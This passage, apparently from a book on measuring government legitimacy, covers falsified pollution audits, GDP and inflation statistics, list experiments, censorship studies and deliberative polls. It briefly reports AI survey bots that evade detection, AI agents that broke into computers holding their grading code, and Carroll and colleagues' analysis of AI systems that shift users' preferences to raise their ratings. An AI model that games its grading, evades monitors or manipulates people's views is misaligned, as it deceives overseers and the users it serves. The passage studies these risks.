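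### Who assigns and pays the auditor

The Chinese studies used reforms that governments had designed for their own purposes, but in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists designed one themselves. Large polluting factories there have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports a violation may well lose the client the next year.

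Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
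4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but independent engineers who took the same measurements found that 59 per cent did. The false readings tended to be just below the legal limit, much like those of the Chinese cities. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report an excessive reading as legal. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they told the truth about factories under the new rules while continuing to lie about the others. This suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' characters.

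The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Honest measurement reduced pollution because the regulator punished the worst offenders and the owners knew it.

Because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, they can't say how much each contributed. Repeat measurements and random assignment may have been important, since China's ministry also assigned the monitors itself and paid them from central funds, yet cities found a way around both safeguards. The Gujarat auditors knew that a second engineer might repeat their measurement within weeks and expose a false reading, which made a side payment less tempting. Random assignment also makes it harder to cultivate a monitor in advance, whereas a Chinese city had the same company for three years and so had time to build a relationship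 with it.

### Lights, prices and jobs

Gross domestic product is harder to check than a reading from a chimney, because it is the sum of millions of transactions and only a government is in a position to add most of them up. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Luis Martínez (2022) compared official GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with satellite measurements of light at night, which increases as economies grow and which governments don't report. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. The estimates imply that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent could be reported as 2.7 per cent.

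An oil state might produce more income per unit of light than a farming country does, and many oil states are autocracies. Martínez therefore allowed for differences in economic structure, and the gap remained. It was concentrated where one would expect cheating, in parts of GDP that depend on the government's own information, such as public spending. It also appeared after countries had become too rich for a World Bank programme that gives cheap loans to the poorest. Until then, a government that exaggerated its growth risked losing those loans. The relation between light and income is far too loose to prove that a particular government lied in a particular year. The check also works partly because no official's career depends on it. If one did, officials could make growth look higher by leaving the street lamps on.

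A government that dislikes a statistic can also replace the official who produces it. Argentina's government did this in 2007, when it removed the official in charge of the consumer price index. Over the next few years, the economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation of about 20 per cent a year, against an official rate of about 8 per cent. In Turkey, President Erdoğan replaced the head of the statistical office in January 2022, weeks after the office reported inflation of 36 per cent for 2021. An independent group of economists had estimated 83 per cent. Fixed weights would protect an outcome index from Erdoğan's speeches about bullets, but not from his replacing the officials who produce its data.

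Political pressure on official statistics has reached even the United States, which had long seemed safe from it. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said without evidence that the figures were rigged. The revisions were unusually large, but revisions are routine because the bureau publishes its first estimate before many employers have answered the survey, then corrects it as late answers arrive. The commissioner doesn't collect the data or calculate the estimate, and normally sees the result only after staff have finished it.

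The bureau's deputy took over, and the figures didn't become more favourable to the government. In September the bureau reported 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June to a loss of 13,000. Trump's first choice for the post, the economist E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, had criticised the bureau's methods and suggested suspending the monthly report. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September after opposition from economists and doubts among Republican senators. In January 2026 Trump nominated Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

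It is encouraging that the staff who did the measuring stayed honest after their superior lost her job. Several hundred civil servants with published methods are hard to corrupt quickly. But a dismissal like this could do its damage slowly, through decisions that leave no trace in any one report, such as which survey to cut when money is short or whether to publish an awkward revision before an election. It also damages trust, because people who have heard the president call the figures rigged may doubt an honest report, even a favorable one that he wants them to believe.

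### Polls, and respondents at five cents each

A government can also interfere with an approval poll without forging answers. In May 2019 the Russian state pollster VTsIOM asked people to name the politicians they trusted, and only about 31 per cent named Vladimir Putin. The Kremlin's spokesman asked for an explanation. Within days, VTsIOM published the results of another question, which asked directly whether people trusted Putin, and 72 per cent said yes. Both figures were probably accurate for the question asked. Russia's main independent pollster, the Levada Center, can choose its own questions, but since 2016 it has been officially labelled a "foreign agent", which might make people reluctant to talk to its interviewers.

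It also matters who respondents think is asking. The Afrobarometer surveys, which independent researchers run across Africa, end by asking people who they believe sent the interviewer. Many say the government, and in the more autocratic countries those people also report more trust in their rulers than other respondents do. Independent control therefore does little to prevent preference falsification when respondents don't believe the survey is independent.

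Online polls avoid sending a stranger to the door, but they make it harder to know who is answering. When the Pew Research Center asked people in an online panel that anyone could join whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12 per cent of those under 30 said yes. Presumably they were clicking through for the money. Language models can now fake survey answers more convincingly. The political scientist Sean Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that keeps up a consistent age, income and set of opinions, and imitates human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8 per cent of the checks that pollsters use to catch inattentive people and bots. Each completed survey cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which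 candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

Those races were close, but moving an approval rating isn't much harder. Suppose an independent, competent pollster surveys 1,000 people online and 450 approve of the government. If the government adds *n* artificial supporters, approval becomes (450 + *n*)/(1,000 + *n*), which reaches 50 per cent at *n* = 100. At Westwood's price, that costs five dollars, and the government doesn't have to bribe the pollster. In practice it would also have to get its fakes into the panel, and a pollster who invites only a random sample of addresses is much safer than one who lets anybody join.

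Defences against fake respondents worsen the older problem of fear. A pollster can exclude machines by checking identity documents or visiting people at home, but people who fear their government will be less candid once they have been identified, even if the pollster sincerely promises to keep their names secret. In a free country the main drawback of these checks is their cost, but in a police state a pollster may have to choose between real people who are afraid to answer and fake respondents.

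### Who monitors the monitor

Each of these remedies gives somebody new the power to falsify the number. China's ministry watched the cities, companies monitored the air for the ministry, and now inspectors watch the companies, but someone could bribe the inspectors. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), that the chain of oversight can end with people who enforce the rules because they care about them. The staff of the Bureau of Labor Statistics seem to have shown that such people exist, but it is hard to design an institution that depends on hiring them.

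In China and Gujarat, the authority at the top of the chain wanted accurate information about those below it. Beijing had reasons to find out how polluted its cities were, and it could jail people who blocked air monitors with cotton. A measure of a *national* government's legitimacy lacks this protection because the government being measured is itself at the top of the chain. China's new regulation allows only the environmental authorities to publish air quality data and forbids anyone else to publish it unlawfully. This may prevent unreliable readings, but it could also stop another embassy from publishing data from its own monitor.

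The alternative to a chain is several monitors who answer to different people and can check one another's work. The embassy could contradict Beijing's figures because Beijing didn't fund it or appoint its staff, and the same is true of a satellite operator in another country. A government would have to capture all the monitors to fool everyone, and a disagreement between them would at least warn outsiders that something was wrong. But foreign monitors also depend on funders, and their data can be cut off without any action by the government they monitor. In March 2025 the American State Department stopped sharing air quality data from its embassies and consulates, citing its budget. An AI system with public duties would also need several independent monitors, and they would have to use equipment it couldn't reach, since in 2026 AI agents under test broke into computers that held the code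 for grading them.

Honest measurement can also make belief-shaping harder, at least about things people can measure. When Chinese cities automated their air-monitoring stations, online searches for face masks roughly tripled and searches for air filters rose by 17 to 20 per cent. Publicity about pollution increased at the same time, so Greenstone and colleagues can't say how much of the rise was due to the better data. But it is harder to persuade residents that their air is clean when they can look up its particle levels on a phone.

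It is much less clear how independent measurement could help once a government has shaped the opinion itself. A satellite can expose a false pollution report because the particles are in the air regardless of what the city reports. Pollsters can't similarly observe what residents would believe without the government's influence. If residents sincerely blame saboteurs for the failing water supply, a second honest pollster will only confirm what the first found.

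## Estimating what people would think without the government's influence

To estimate what residents would think of the waterworks without the ministry's influence, a researcher has to correct first for their fear of answering honestly and then for years of broadcasts about saboteurs. Social scientists have a standard method of correcting for fear, though it works less well than they once hoped. To correct for the broadcasts, they need to find some of the few people who missed them.

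### How many of these politicians do you support?

The standard tool is the list experiment, the question format that Buckley and colleagues used to check whether an unflattering account of Putin's rating had really changed Russians' minds. In January 2015, interviewers from the Levada Center showed some Russians a list of three politicians and asked how many of them they supported, but not which ones. Other Russians, picked at random, saw the same list with Vladimir Putin's name added. As Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues explain in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2022), people who saw the short list supported 1.11 politicians on average, and people who saw the long one supported 1.92. Since chance decided who saw which list, only Putin's name should account for the difference, and his estimated support is

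$$1.92 - 1.11 = 0.81,$$

or 81 per cent. When interviewers asked directly, 86 per cent said they supported him. The gap of five points was within the margin of error, so there was little sign that Russians were lying about Putin in 2015.

The long list hides a respondent's view of Putin if he answers "two", but not if he answers "none", so a cautious person who supports nobody might say "one" instead. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, an earlier memo by the same team, works out how large this effect could be. In January 2015, 37 per cent of those who saw Putin listed with other current politicians said they supported exactly one. If all of them really supported nobody, Putin's estimated support would drop to 44 per cent. But then no one in Russia would support Putin and dislike the other three, which is hard to believe.

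Anonymity also makes estimates less precise. In March 2021, the margin of error on Putin's support was about 2.5 points either way for the direct question and about 10 for the list experiment. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so to match the direct question, the list experiment would have needed about sixteen times as many people, or some 25,000 instead of 1,600.

A more serious problem appeared when the team repeated the study in 2020 and 2021. By then the state had poisoned and jailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russians had more reason to be careful. The lists now showed much less support for Putin than the direct question did. But the researchers had also run lists for people Russians could safely dislike, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

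| 2021 survey | Support when asked directly | Support in the list experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Putin (March) | 63% | 40% or 44%, depending on the list |
| Fidel Castro (March) | 56% | 34% |
| Leonid Brezhnev (June) | 61% | 39% |
| Navalny (March) | 22% | 23% |

It is very unlikely that a fifth of Russians were afraid to tell a pollster that they disapproved of Castro. Apparently people count less carefully when a list is longer, an error that Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. It lowered the estimate of Castro's approval by only 9 points in 2015, but by 22 in 2021. Adding 22 points to Putin's list estimates gives 62 to 66 per cent, almost exactly what people said when asked directly. Adding 9 gives 49 to 53 per cent, which would imply a good deal of hidden opposition.

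Navalny's figures make it harder to choose between these corrections. His list estimate showed no deflation, either because the error doesn't affect every politician equally or because deflation cancelled out the support that people were afraid to admit. If the error varies between politicians, Castro's 22 points are weak evidence about Putin. In the journal version of the paper, which has data up to mid-2022, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) put the apparent gap for Putin at 10 to 20 points, but lean towards thinking he was about as popular as the polls indicated.

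### Who people think is asking

Another way to detect fear is to compare people who think the government is listening with people who don't. The Afrobarometer's last question, about who respondents think sent the interviewer, makes this possible. In Guinea in 2013, 45 per cent of respondents said they trusted President Alpha Condé "a lot". Tannenberg (2017), in *The autocratic trust bias*, reports that the share was 56 per cent among people who thought the government had sent the interviewer and 31 per cent among the rest. In Ghana, which is far more democratic, the two groups were only 4 points apart.

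Tannenberg found the same pattern in data on more than 140,000 people in 36 countries. In the more autocratic ones, people who suspected the government also reported less corruption in the president's office, less trust in opposition parties and less enthusiasm for democracy. These suspicions weren't randomly assigned, so the people who held them may have differed in other ways, perhaps by being more loyal. Tannenberg controlled for factors such as age, education and poverty, and checked answers to questions that no government would care about. In the larger and more recent surveys that included such questions, suspicious respondents trusted their neighbours and relatives no more than others did, though an earlier survey of 17 countries showed a difference.

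Kenya provides some of the better evidence that fear is the cause. Suspicion made no significant difference to Kenyans' stated trust in their president in 2003 or 2005. After the political violence of 2007 and 2008, which killed about 1,300 people, suspicious respondents were 12 points more likely to say they trusted him a lot. Sudan doesn't fit this explanation, because people there who suspected the government were less likely to report high trust in Omar al-Bashir, one of the continent's most repressive rulers.

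The method measures the difference between two groups, not the true level of trust. Guineans who believed the survey was independent may still have worried about where their answers would end up, in which case 31 per cent was also too high. Even so, a bias of up to 25 points that grows as a country becomes less democratic is a problem for indexes that rank countries on survey answers. It is one possible explanation for why Egypt outscored Denmark on the survey part of Gilley's index.

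### China's 90 per cent

China's figures have caused more argument than any other country's. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) notes that 94.6 per cent of Chinese respondents to the 2018 World Values Survey expressed "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government. If the figure is accurate, the Chinese government has more descriptive legitimacy than almost any democracy.

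Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, think direct questions badly inflate measured support for the Communist Party. They found over 90 per cent support when they asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent in list experiments. They treat the list estimate as an upper bound, since people who are afraid of a direct question may not trust a list either. They also estimate that fear keeps about 40 per cent of citizens from joining protests against the government, and they urge other scholars to stop using direct questions in China.

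The anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that support is high and mostly real. His *Support for government in China* collects results from other list experiments. One found trust in the national government only 4 points lower than the direct question did. Others found trust in national leaders at 62 per cent, confidence in the national government at 66 per cent and support for the central government at 77 per cent. These figures are below 90 per cent but still clear majorities, and Hickel argues that the method introduces its own errors.

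The Russian results suggest how large those errors might be. If Chinese respondents undercounted as Russians did in 2015, adding about 9 points would raise the estimates from 62 to 77 per cent to 71 to 86. Adding the 22 points found in 2021 would raise them to 84 to 99, in line with the direct surveys. A Russian correction can't simply be applied to China, but 50 to 70 per cent is an upper bound only if the lists are free of deflation. Frye and colleagues recommend that every list experiment on a politician include a harmless figure like Castro as a check.

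*In Search of Self-Censorship* compares how often people skip survey questions about their regime with how often they skip harmless ones. In many autocracies, citizens skip the political questions no more often than people in democracies do, which casts doubt on the idea that they secretly despise their rulers. But for a frightened person, praising the government is safer than refusing to answer. Tannenberg expected no extra refusals from people who suspected the government was behind the survey, because a refusal draws attention. *In Search of Self-Censorship* also found more self-censorship where the chief executive faces no electoral competition, as in China.

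Both sides could accept that most Chinese people sincerely support the central government, and that some of the 90-odd per cent who say they do don't. Nicholson and Huang come close to this position in *Making the List*, which finds that people overreport their trust, that a majority are trusting even so, and that people both trust and fear the central government more than their local one. The remaining dispute, over roughly 20 or 30 percentage points, is only about whether people mean what they say.

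### Honest answers from people who have heard one side

The political scientist Natalie Letsa spent a year travelling around Cameroon, whose government outsiders had long assumed to be deeply unpopular. In an interview for Democracy Paradox, *Natalie Wenzell Letsa Describes the Autocratic Voter* (2026), Letsa recalls being surprised to meet ordinary people who genuinely supported the government. A list experiment would correctly count these people as sincere, but it couldn't show how they came to hold their views. Frye's team raised the same concern about their first results, since pro-Kremlin media may have shaped the opinions that Russians were honestly reporting.

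Measuring people's automatic reactions instead of their stated opinions doesn't necessarily remove the government's influence. In *In Government We Trust*, Huang, Intawan and Nicholson gave Chinese respondents an implicit association test, which infers automatic reactions from how quickly people sort words. They found automatic trust in government that was unrelated to the trust people reported. Concern for how an answer would look affected reported trust. But education and urban residence, which the researchers treat as signs of early political socialisation, were associated with more automatic trust and less reported trust. If they are right, upbringing had shaped automatic trust in the government's favour, so a measure that relied on automatic reactions would reduce the effect of people's concern for appearances but increase the effect of their early socialisation.

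Correcting for lying can give a very different result from correcting for the government's influence on beliefs, as an experiment with students in Beijing shows. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) first used a list experiment to check whether the students were lying about the statement "I completely trust the central government of China". The list experiment implied that 69.7 per cent disagreed, and 68.9 per cent said so when asked directly. The students were evidently telling the truth, so correcting for preference falsification would have changed little. But when Chen and Yang got some of them to read an uncensored newspaper, those students' trust in the central government ended up 21.3 per cent lower than that of students who hadn't read it.

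### A free way round the firewall

Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates from two universities in November 2015. They set aside 331 who already had software for getting round the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China, and divided the others at random. About two-thirds received such software free for 18 months. About two-thirds, some with the free software and some without, were encouraged to read foreign news. The encouragement consisted of newsletters for two months and a four-round quiz for another two. Each round paid $2.50 to anyone who could find the answer on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition.

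Free software did almost nothing by itself. Only 55 per cent of students who got it without encouragement switched it on, and fewer than 5 per cent of its active users regularly read foreign news. Students who also got the encouragement were soon spending 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*, and many kept reading after the quizzes stopped. By the final survey in April 2017 they differed from the other students in several ways:

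- Their trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale, which works out at about 5.8 instead of 7.4.
- They rated the government's economic performance 1.25 points lower and its political performance 1.31 points lower.
- They expected the economy to grow by 5.9 per cent that year, where the others expected 6.8.
- About 35 per cent planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

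The experiment supports two estimates of how much censorship had added to these students' trust, 1.58 points and zero. Students who got only the software could read whatever they liked, and their trust didn't change, so by that comparison the firewall had added nothing. Chen and Yang reply, in effect, that censorship works partly by keeping people from wanting what it hides. Students undervalued foreign news because they had never read any, and once they had, they were willing to pay for it. The better estimate is 1.58 if the government caused that lack of interest, and zero if students everywhere would rather watch videos. In Kalla's chatbot experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion did far less than one conversation that people had to sit through, which makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

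The encouraged students' opinions were still influenced, in their case by the *New York Times*. Chen and Yang say they can't tell whether foreign media gave students facts or merely persuaded them, and the students' forecasts give a reason to doubt that reading the newspaper made them better informed. Those who had read it predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 about 260 points below its actual level, while the other students' predictions were only about 60 points too high. The readers also overestimated American growth by more than the others did.

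Correcting for the government's influence may raise the estimate of its support rather than lower it. Kern and Hainmueller found that East Germans became more content with their regime when they could watch Western television. A researcher who assumed that people think worse of their rulers without censorship would have adjusted East German opinion in the wrong direction.

### New textbooks, province by province

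A government that runs the schools can start shaping people's beliefs well before they are adults, when censorship would affect them. China rewrote its school curriculum between 2004 and 2010 with the stated aim of shaping young people's political views. It introduced the new textbooks in different provinces in different years, which let economists measure their effect. For *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had studied from the old books and some from the new.

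They couldn't just compare students by the books they had used, because students from one province may differ from students from another, and younger students from older ones. Instead they used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose (with invented numbers) that in one province the last class to use the old books has an average trust in government of 60, and the next class, which uses the new ones, has 68. In a second province, which keeps the old books for both years, the same two classes have 61 and 64. Trust rose by 3 points where the books stayed the same, so the books' own effect is

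$$(68 - 60) - (64 - 61) = 5.$$

The method requires that trust would have risen by the same 3 points in both provinces if neither had changed its books. This is easier to check when many provinces switched at different times.

The reform often changed students' views as intended. In the published version, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) report that students who had used the new textbooks viewed China's governance more positively, had changed their views on democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence that the reform changed their behaviour was mixed. The effect on their views lasted after they left school, even though they were at one of the country's best universities and had every opportunity to hear other opinions.

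Both sets of textbooks came from the same state, though, so the study measures the effect of replacing one government attempt to shape opinion with another. That makes it hard to use for estimating uninfluenced opinion, because a student who had used the old books is no closer to an unschooled opinion than one who had used the new. If the old and new books had been equally effective propaganda, the estimate would have been zero.

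### Influence that pays from the third step

Both studies compare opinion under one kind of influence with opinion under another. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper on changing preferences described reward lock-in, aim to define influence by comparison with a case where there is none. They write about AI systems and individual users, but note that the same model could describe the combined preferences of a whole society.

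Their baseline is a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ under which the system always does nothing. Even then people's opinions would change, and Carroll and colleagues call the range of paths they might take, with its probabilities, the natural evolution. If $\theta_t$ is a person's state of mind at time $t$, including beliefs and emotions as well as wants, a policy $\pi$ influences the person when

$$P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0, \theta_1, \ldots \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

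Any difference counts, good or bad. A therapist who cures a phobia has influenced the patient just as much as a conman has.

In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he rates the first showing at −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gains nothing by showing him the theories if it plans only two steps ahead. If it plans three or more, showing them is its best policy, even if it reports his satisfaction accurately.

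Carroll and colleagues prove that the example's result holds generally in simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person if it can score better on average after the change than it ever could before.

Making the system shortsighted works in Bob's case but backfires in others. Clickbait attracts readers immediately and loses their trust later, so only a system that looks ahead will avoid it. Governments have the same problem with terms of office. A cabinet that faces voters in a year has little to gain from rewriting the primary school curriculum, but it has good reason to announce a victory over the saboteurs that will look foolish in two years.

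### Whose opinion should do the judging?

Since the planning horizon doesn't solve the problem, Carroll and colleagues ask *when* a person's opinion should count, which matters just as much for a government. Suppose a ministry can broadcast its series about saboteurs every year for five years. Sceptical residents rate a year of broadcasts at −100, believers rate it at +100, and a year without broadcasts scores zero. A year of broadcasts turns sceptics into believers, and a year without them turns believers back into sceptics. The table shows the ministry's total score for broadcasting every year, depending on whose opinion counts and whether residents begin as sceptics or believers.

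| Opinion that does the judging | Residents begin as sceptics | Residents begin as believers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion at the time, as in a running approval poll | +300 | +500 |
| Opinion at the end, as in an election | +500 | +500 |
| Opinion at the start | −500 | +500 |
| Opinion as it would have developed without broadcasts | −500 | −300 |

A government can use propaganda to raise its score on the measures in the first two rows, whatever residents thought at the start. An election is the worse of the two in this example, because by the end no remaining resident remembers disliking the first year.

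Judging by initial opinion protects the sceptics, but it does the opposite for residents whom an earlier government has already won over, since the ministry now loses points if it stops broadcasting. If some of them began to doubt the story on their own, the measure would reward the ministry for winning them back. Judging by initial opinion can also reward influence that leaves people worse off by their own later judgement. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that serves his initial wishes will persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he rates each day of that life at −10.

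Judging by the natural course of opinion (the last row) does best in the table. It is the same idea as Armstrong's envelope, which holds the note people would have written if nobody had switched the system on. It discourages the broadcasts even when residents begin as believers, because without the broadcasts they would have stopped believing after a year. But it fails in the poet's case. He would have gone on wanting to write if the system had left him alone, so the system keeps scoring well for giving him a life he hates. Similarly, if a city's residents have always dreamed of hosting the Olympics, a government that hosts them could score well while everyone complains about the debt. The measure also gives no credit for real improvements in what people think. If a school cures its pupils of a prejudice, it is still judged by the views of the prejudiced adults they would otherwise have become.

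A stricter rule forbids all influence on opinion. The system may please people as they actually are, but only through actions that leave their opinions on the natural course. This rules out propaganda along with nearly everything else. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy left was to do nothing. A ministry that mended the pipes would probably break the rule, because people who have had running water for a year expect it and hold the next government to a higher standard.

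Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is more permissive. A policy is acceptable if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction. From the acceptable policies, the system picks one for which no alternative would be rated higher by one version without being rated lower by another. Influence is therefore allowed if the person would approve of it both before and after. Learning to read would presumably pass, but corrupting Bob fails because the original Bob objects.

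Each version of a person has a veto, however, so a more persuasive system, which can bring about more versions, faces more vetoes. A ministry able to teach residents to value sacrifice above running water must count the objections of those hypothetical residents, who would see working pipes as a moral decline. It could then cite those objections to defend repairing nothing. Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction may often be the only policy that passes. They suggest asking in such cases whether to build the system at all, which is reasonable advice for a chatbot but of little help when the system is a city's government.

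The paper examines eight ways of choosing the judge, including one that singles out a "correct" set of preferences, such as a person's idealised ones. Each either rewards some influence that people might well object to or is too cautious to be much use.

### The state that does nothing

These definitions need a description of what would happen if the system did nothing. That is fairly easy to get for some AI systems. For example, an operator can switch a chatbot off and see how people get on without it. Carroll and colleagues admit that it can be much harder in other cases, and argue that this difficulty is a reason for caution about influence.

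A state has to run schools or let others run them, and either choice shapes what children think. If it closed its schools, it would leave children's opinions to the influence of parents, churches and local employers. No curriculum can serve as a neutral baseline, because every history lesson has to begin somewhere and leave something out. An AI system that had run a city for a decade would also leave no neutral baseline. Someone could switch it off, but what residents thought afterwards would depend on who took over the schools and the benefits office.

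In practice, researchers have to use some other condition in place of no government influence, such as last year's textbooks or a foreign newspaper, and their estimate depends on which they pick. In the Beijing experiment, the estimated influence was zero if "uncensored" meant having the chance to read foreign news and 1.58 points if it meant actually reading it, so an official allowed to choose the definition would choose the first.

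People who have escaped a government's influence differ from their neighbours in other ways too. Before the experiment, 22 per cent of Chen and Yang's recruits at the better university already had software to get round the firewall, against 3.4 per cent at the other one. They came from richer and politically better-connected families. Nationally, only about 3 per cent of internet users regularly bought such software. It would be a mistake to use these students' views to estimate what a farmer in Gansu would think without censorship, and random assignment solves the problem only for the kind of people who take part. Chen and Yang say their results from elite students could overstate or understate the effect on everyone else.

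Information also leaks between the groups. When a student in the experiment read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it, which was too little to distort the comparison much. Information flowing the other way is a harder problem. A student who reads the *New York Times* for five minutes a week still lives among teachers, friends and parents who hear only the official news, so the experiment estimates what happens when one person escapes censorship and everyone else remains under it. If everyone escaped together, they would talk to one another and might start newspapers or protests. Chen and Yang's simulation suggests that giving many more students access alone would leave most of them uninformed, but that if every student also got the encouragement, enough of them would read and talk for the news to reach the entire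 student population.

A further problem is that earlier governments helped to form whatever opinion researchers use as a baseline. Suppose a reformer takes over from a dictator who ran the schools for forty years, then opens the archives, and opinion of the old regime collapses. By the definition above, the reformer has influenced people enormously, and a measure that corrected for this influence would count the dictator's former admirers as if they still admired him. Researchers could move the baseline to a time before the dictatorship, but most people alive today held no opinions then, and the king who ruled at the time also shaped opinion through schools. Rossi's filter faces a version of the same difficulty, but Rossi can at least ask whose power was at work, while a baseline of inaction treats everything that happened before the current government took office as natural.

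A government that expects to be measured this way can do its persuading before the baseline date, so that the opinions it has planted count as people's own. It can also prevent the comparison. Chen and Yang had to cut short their recruitment at the second university because of what they call "severe political pressure". Cantoni and colleagues could measure the effect of the new textbooks only because Beijing had introduced them a few provinces at a time, for administrative reasons. If every school in China had switched at the same time, there would have been no provinces to compare.

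## Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, asks what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly, rather than what they would think without the government's influence. A deliberative poll is meant to find this out by surveying a random sample of people before and after they study and discuss the issue. This can improve the conditions in which they make up their minds, though it can't undo the effects of their schooling.

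Most people have little reason to study public issues, because one opinion among millions hardly ever makes a difference. A city that polls its residents about the waterworks will therefore get many answers that repeat the last thing people heard, possibly from the water ministry. If it consults engineers instead, it will get informed answers, but from people who aren't much like the residents. Fishkin wants opinions that are both informed and representative.

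Fishkin and his collaborators have produced much of the evidence on how well deliberative polls work. He also owns the trade mark "Deliberative Polling", and the fees from it support research at his Stanford centre, so it's worth looking at their data as well as their conclusions.

### From the first survey to the second

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the full procedure.

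1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public. Open meetings attract people with spare time, strong feelings or money at stake, and a random draw removes that bias as long as most of the people drawn turn up.
2. They survey the sample before anyone has seen any material. This records ordinary opinion, so nobody has to guess later what the discussions changed.
3. Participants receive a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. The briefing reduces ignorance, and an advisory committee of people who disagree with one another checks it for slant.
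4. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, to which the organisers assign them at random. People mostly talk politics with those who already agree with them, and a random group breaks that habit. A trained moderator stops confident speakers from taking over and gives no hint of their own views.
5. Each group agrees on questions, and experts with opposing views answer them in front of everybody. No single authority gets to settle the facts.
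6. Participants fill in the first questionnaire again, in confidence. They never vote or raise their hands, and the group doesn't have to agree on anything, so there is little pressure to side with the majority.
7. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without attending. If the news has changed everyone's opinion in the meantime, the control group's answers will show it.

Several of these steps respond to an objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that discussion tends to make groups more extreme. A group that leans one way hears more arguments for that side, and its members like to fit in. The balanced briefing and opposing experts address the imbalance in arguments, and the confidential questionnaire addresses the desire to fit in.

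Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers have tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who received only the information showed little or no change of opinion. Discussion seems to be essential, which is a good reason to hold the meeting even though posting everyone the briefing would be much cheaper. It is also a reason to worry about who runs the meeting, since a government that left the briefing alone could still have a lot of influence over the discussions.

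### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in a Dallas hotel discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A research organisation at the University of Chicago recruited them and a control group of 844 who stayed at home. Before and after the weekend, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

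Fishkin's team classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of Republicans chose one end of the scale, at least 15 per cent of Democrats chose the other, and most members of each party leaned towards their own party's end. Some of the changes in opinion were very large.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
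| Reduce the number of refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The two parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The convergence was significant compared with the control group, whose views hardly changed, on 20 proposals, counting the trade agreement that both parties ended up supporting. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans also rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

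People who began at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. They could only move in that direction, so some of this shift would appear in any second survey, but they moved significantly more than people with equally extreme views in the control group. Republicans also moved left on immigration while Democrats moved right on public spending, which is reassuring because organisers who had slanted the materials in one party's favour would probably have got more uniform results.

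The changes in policy opinions mostly didn't last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the long-term effect on policy opinions seemed to disappear.

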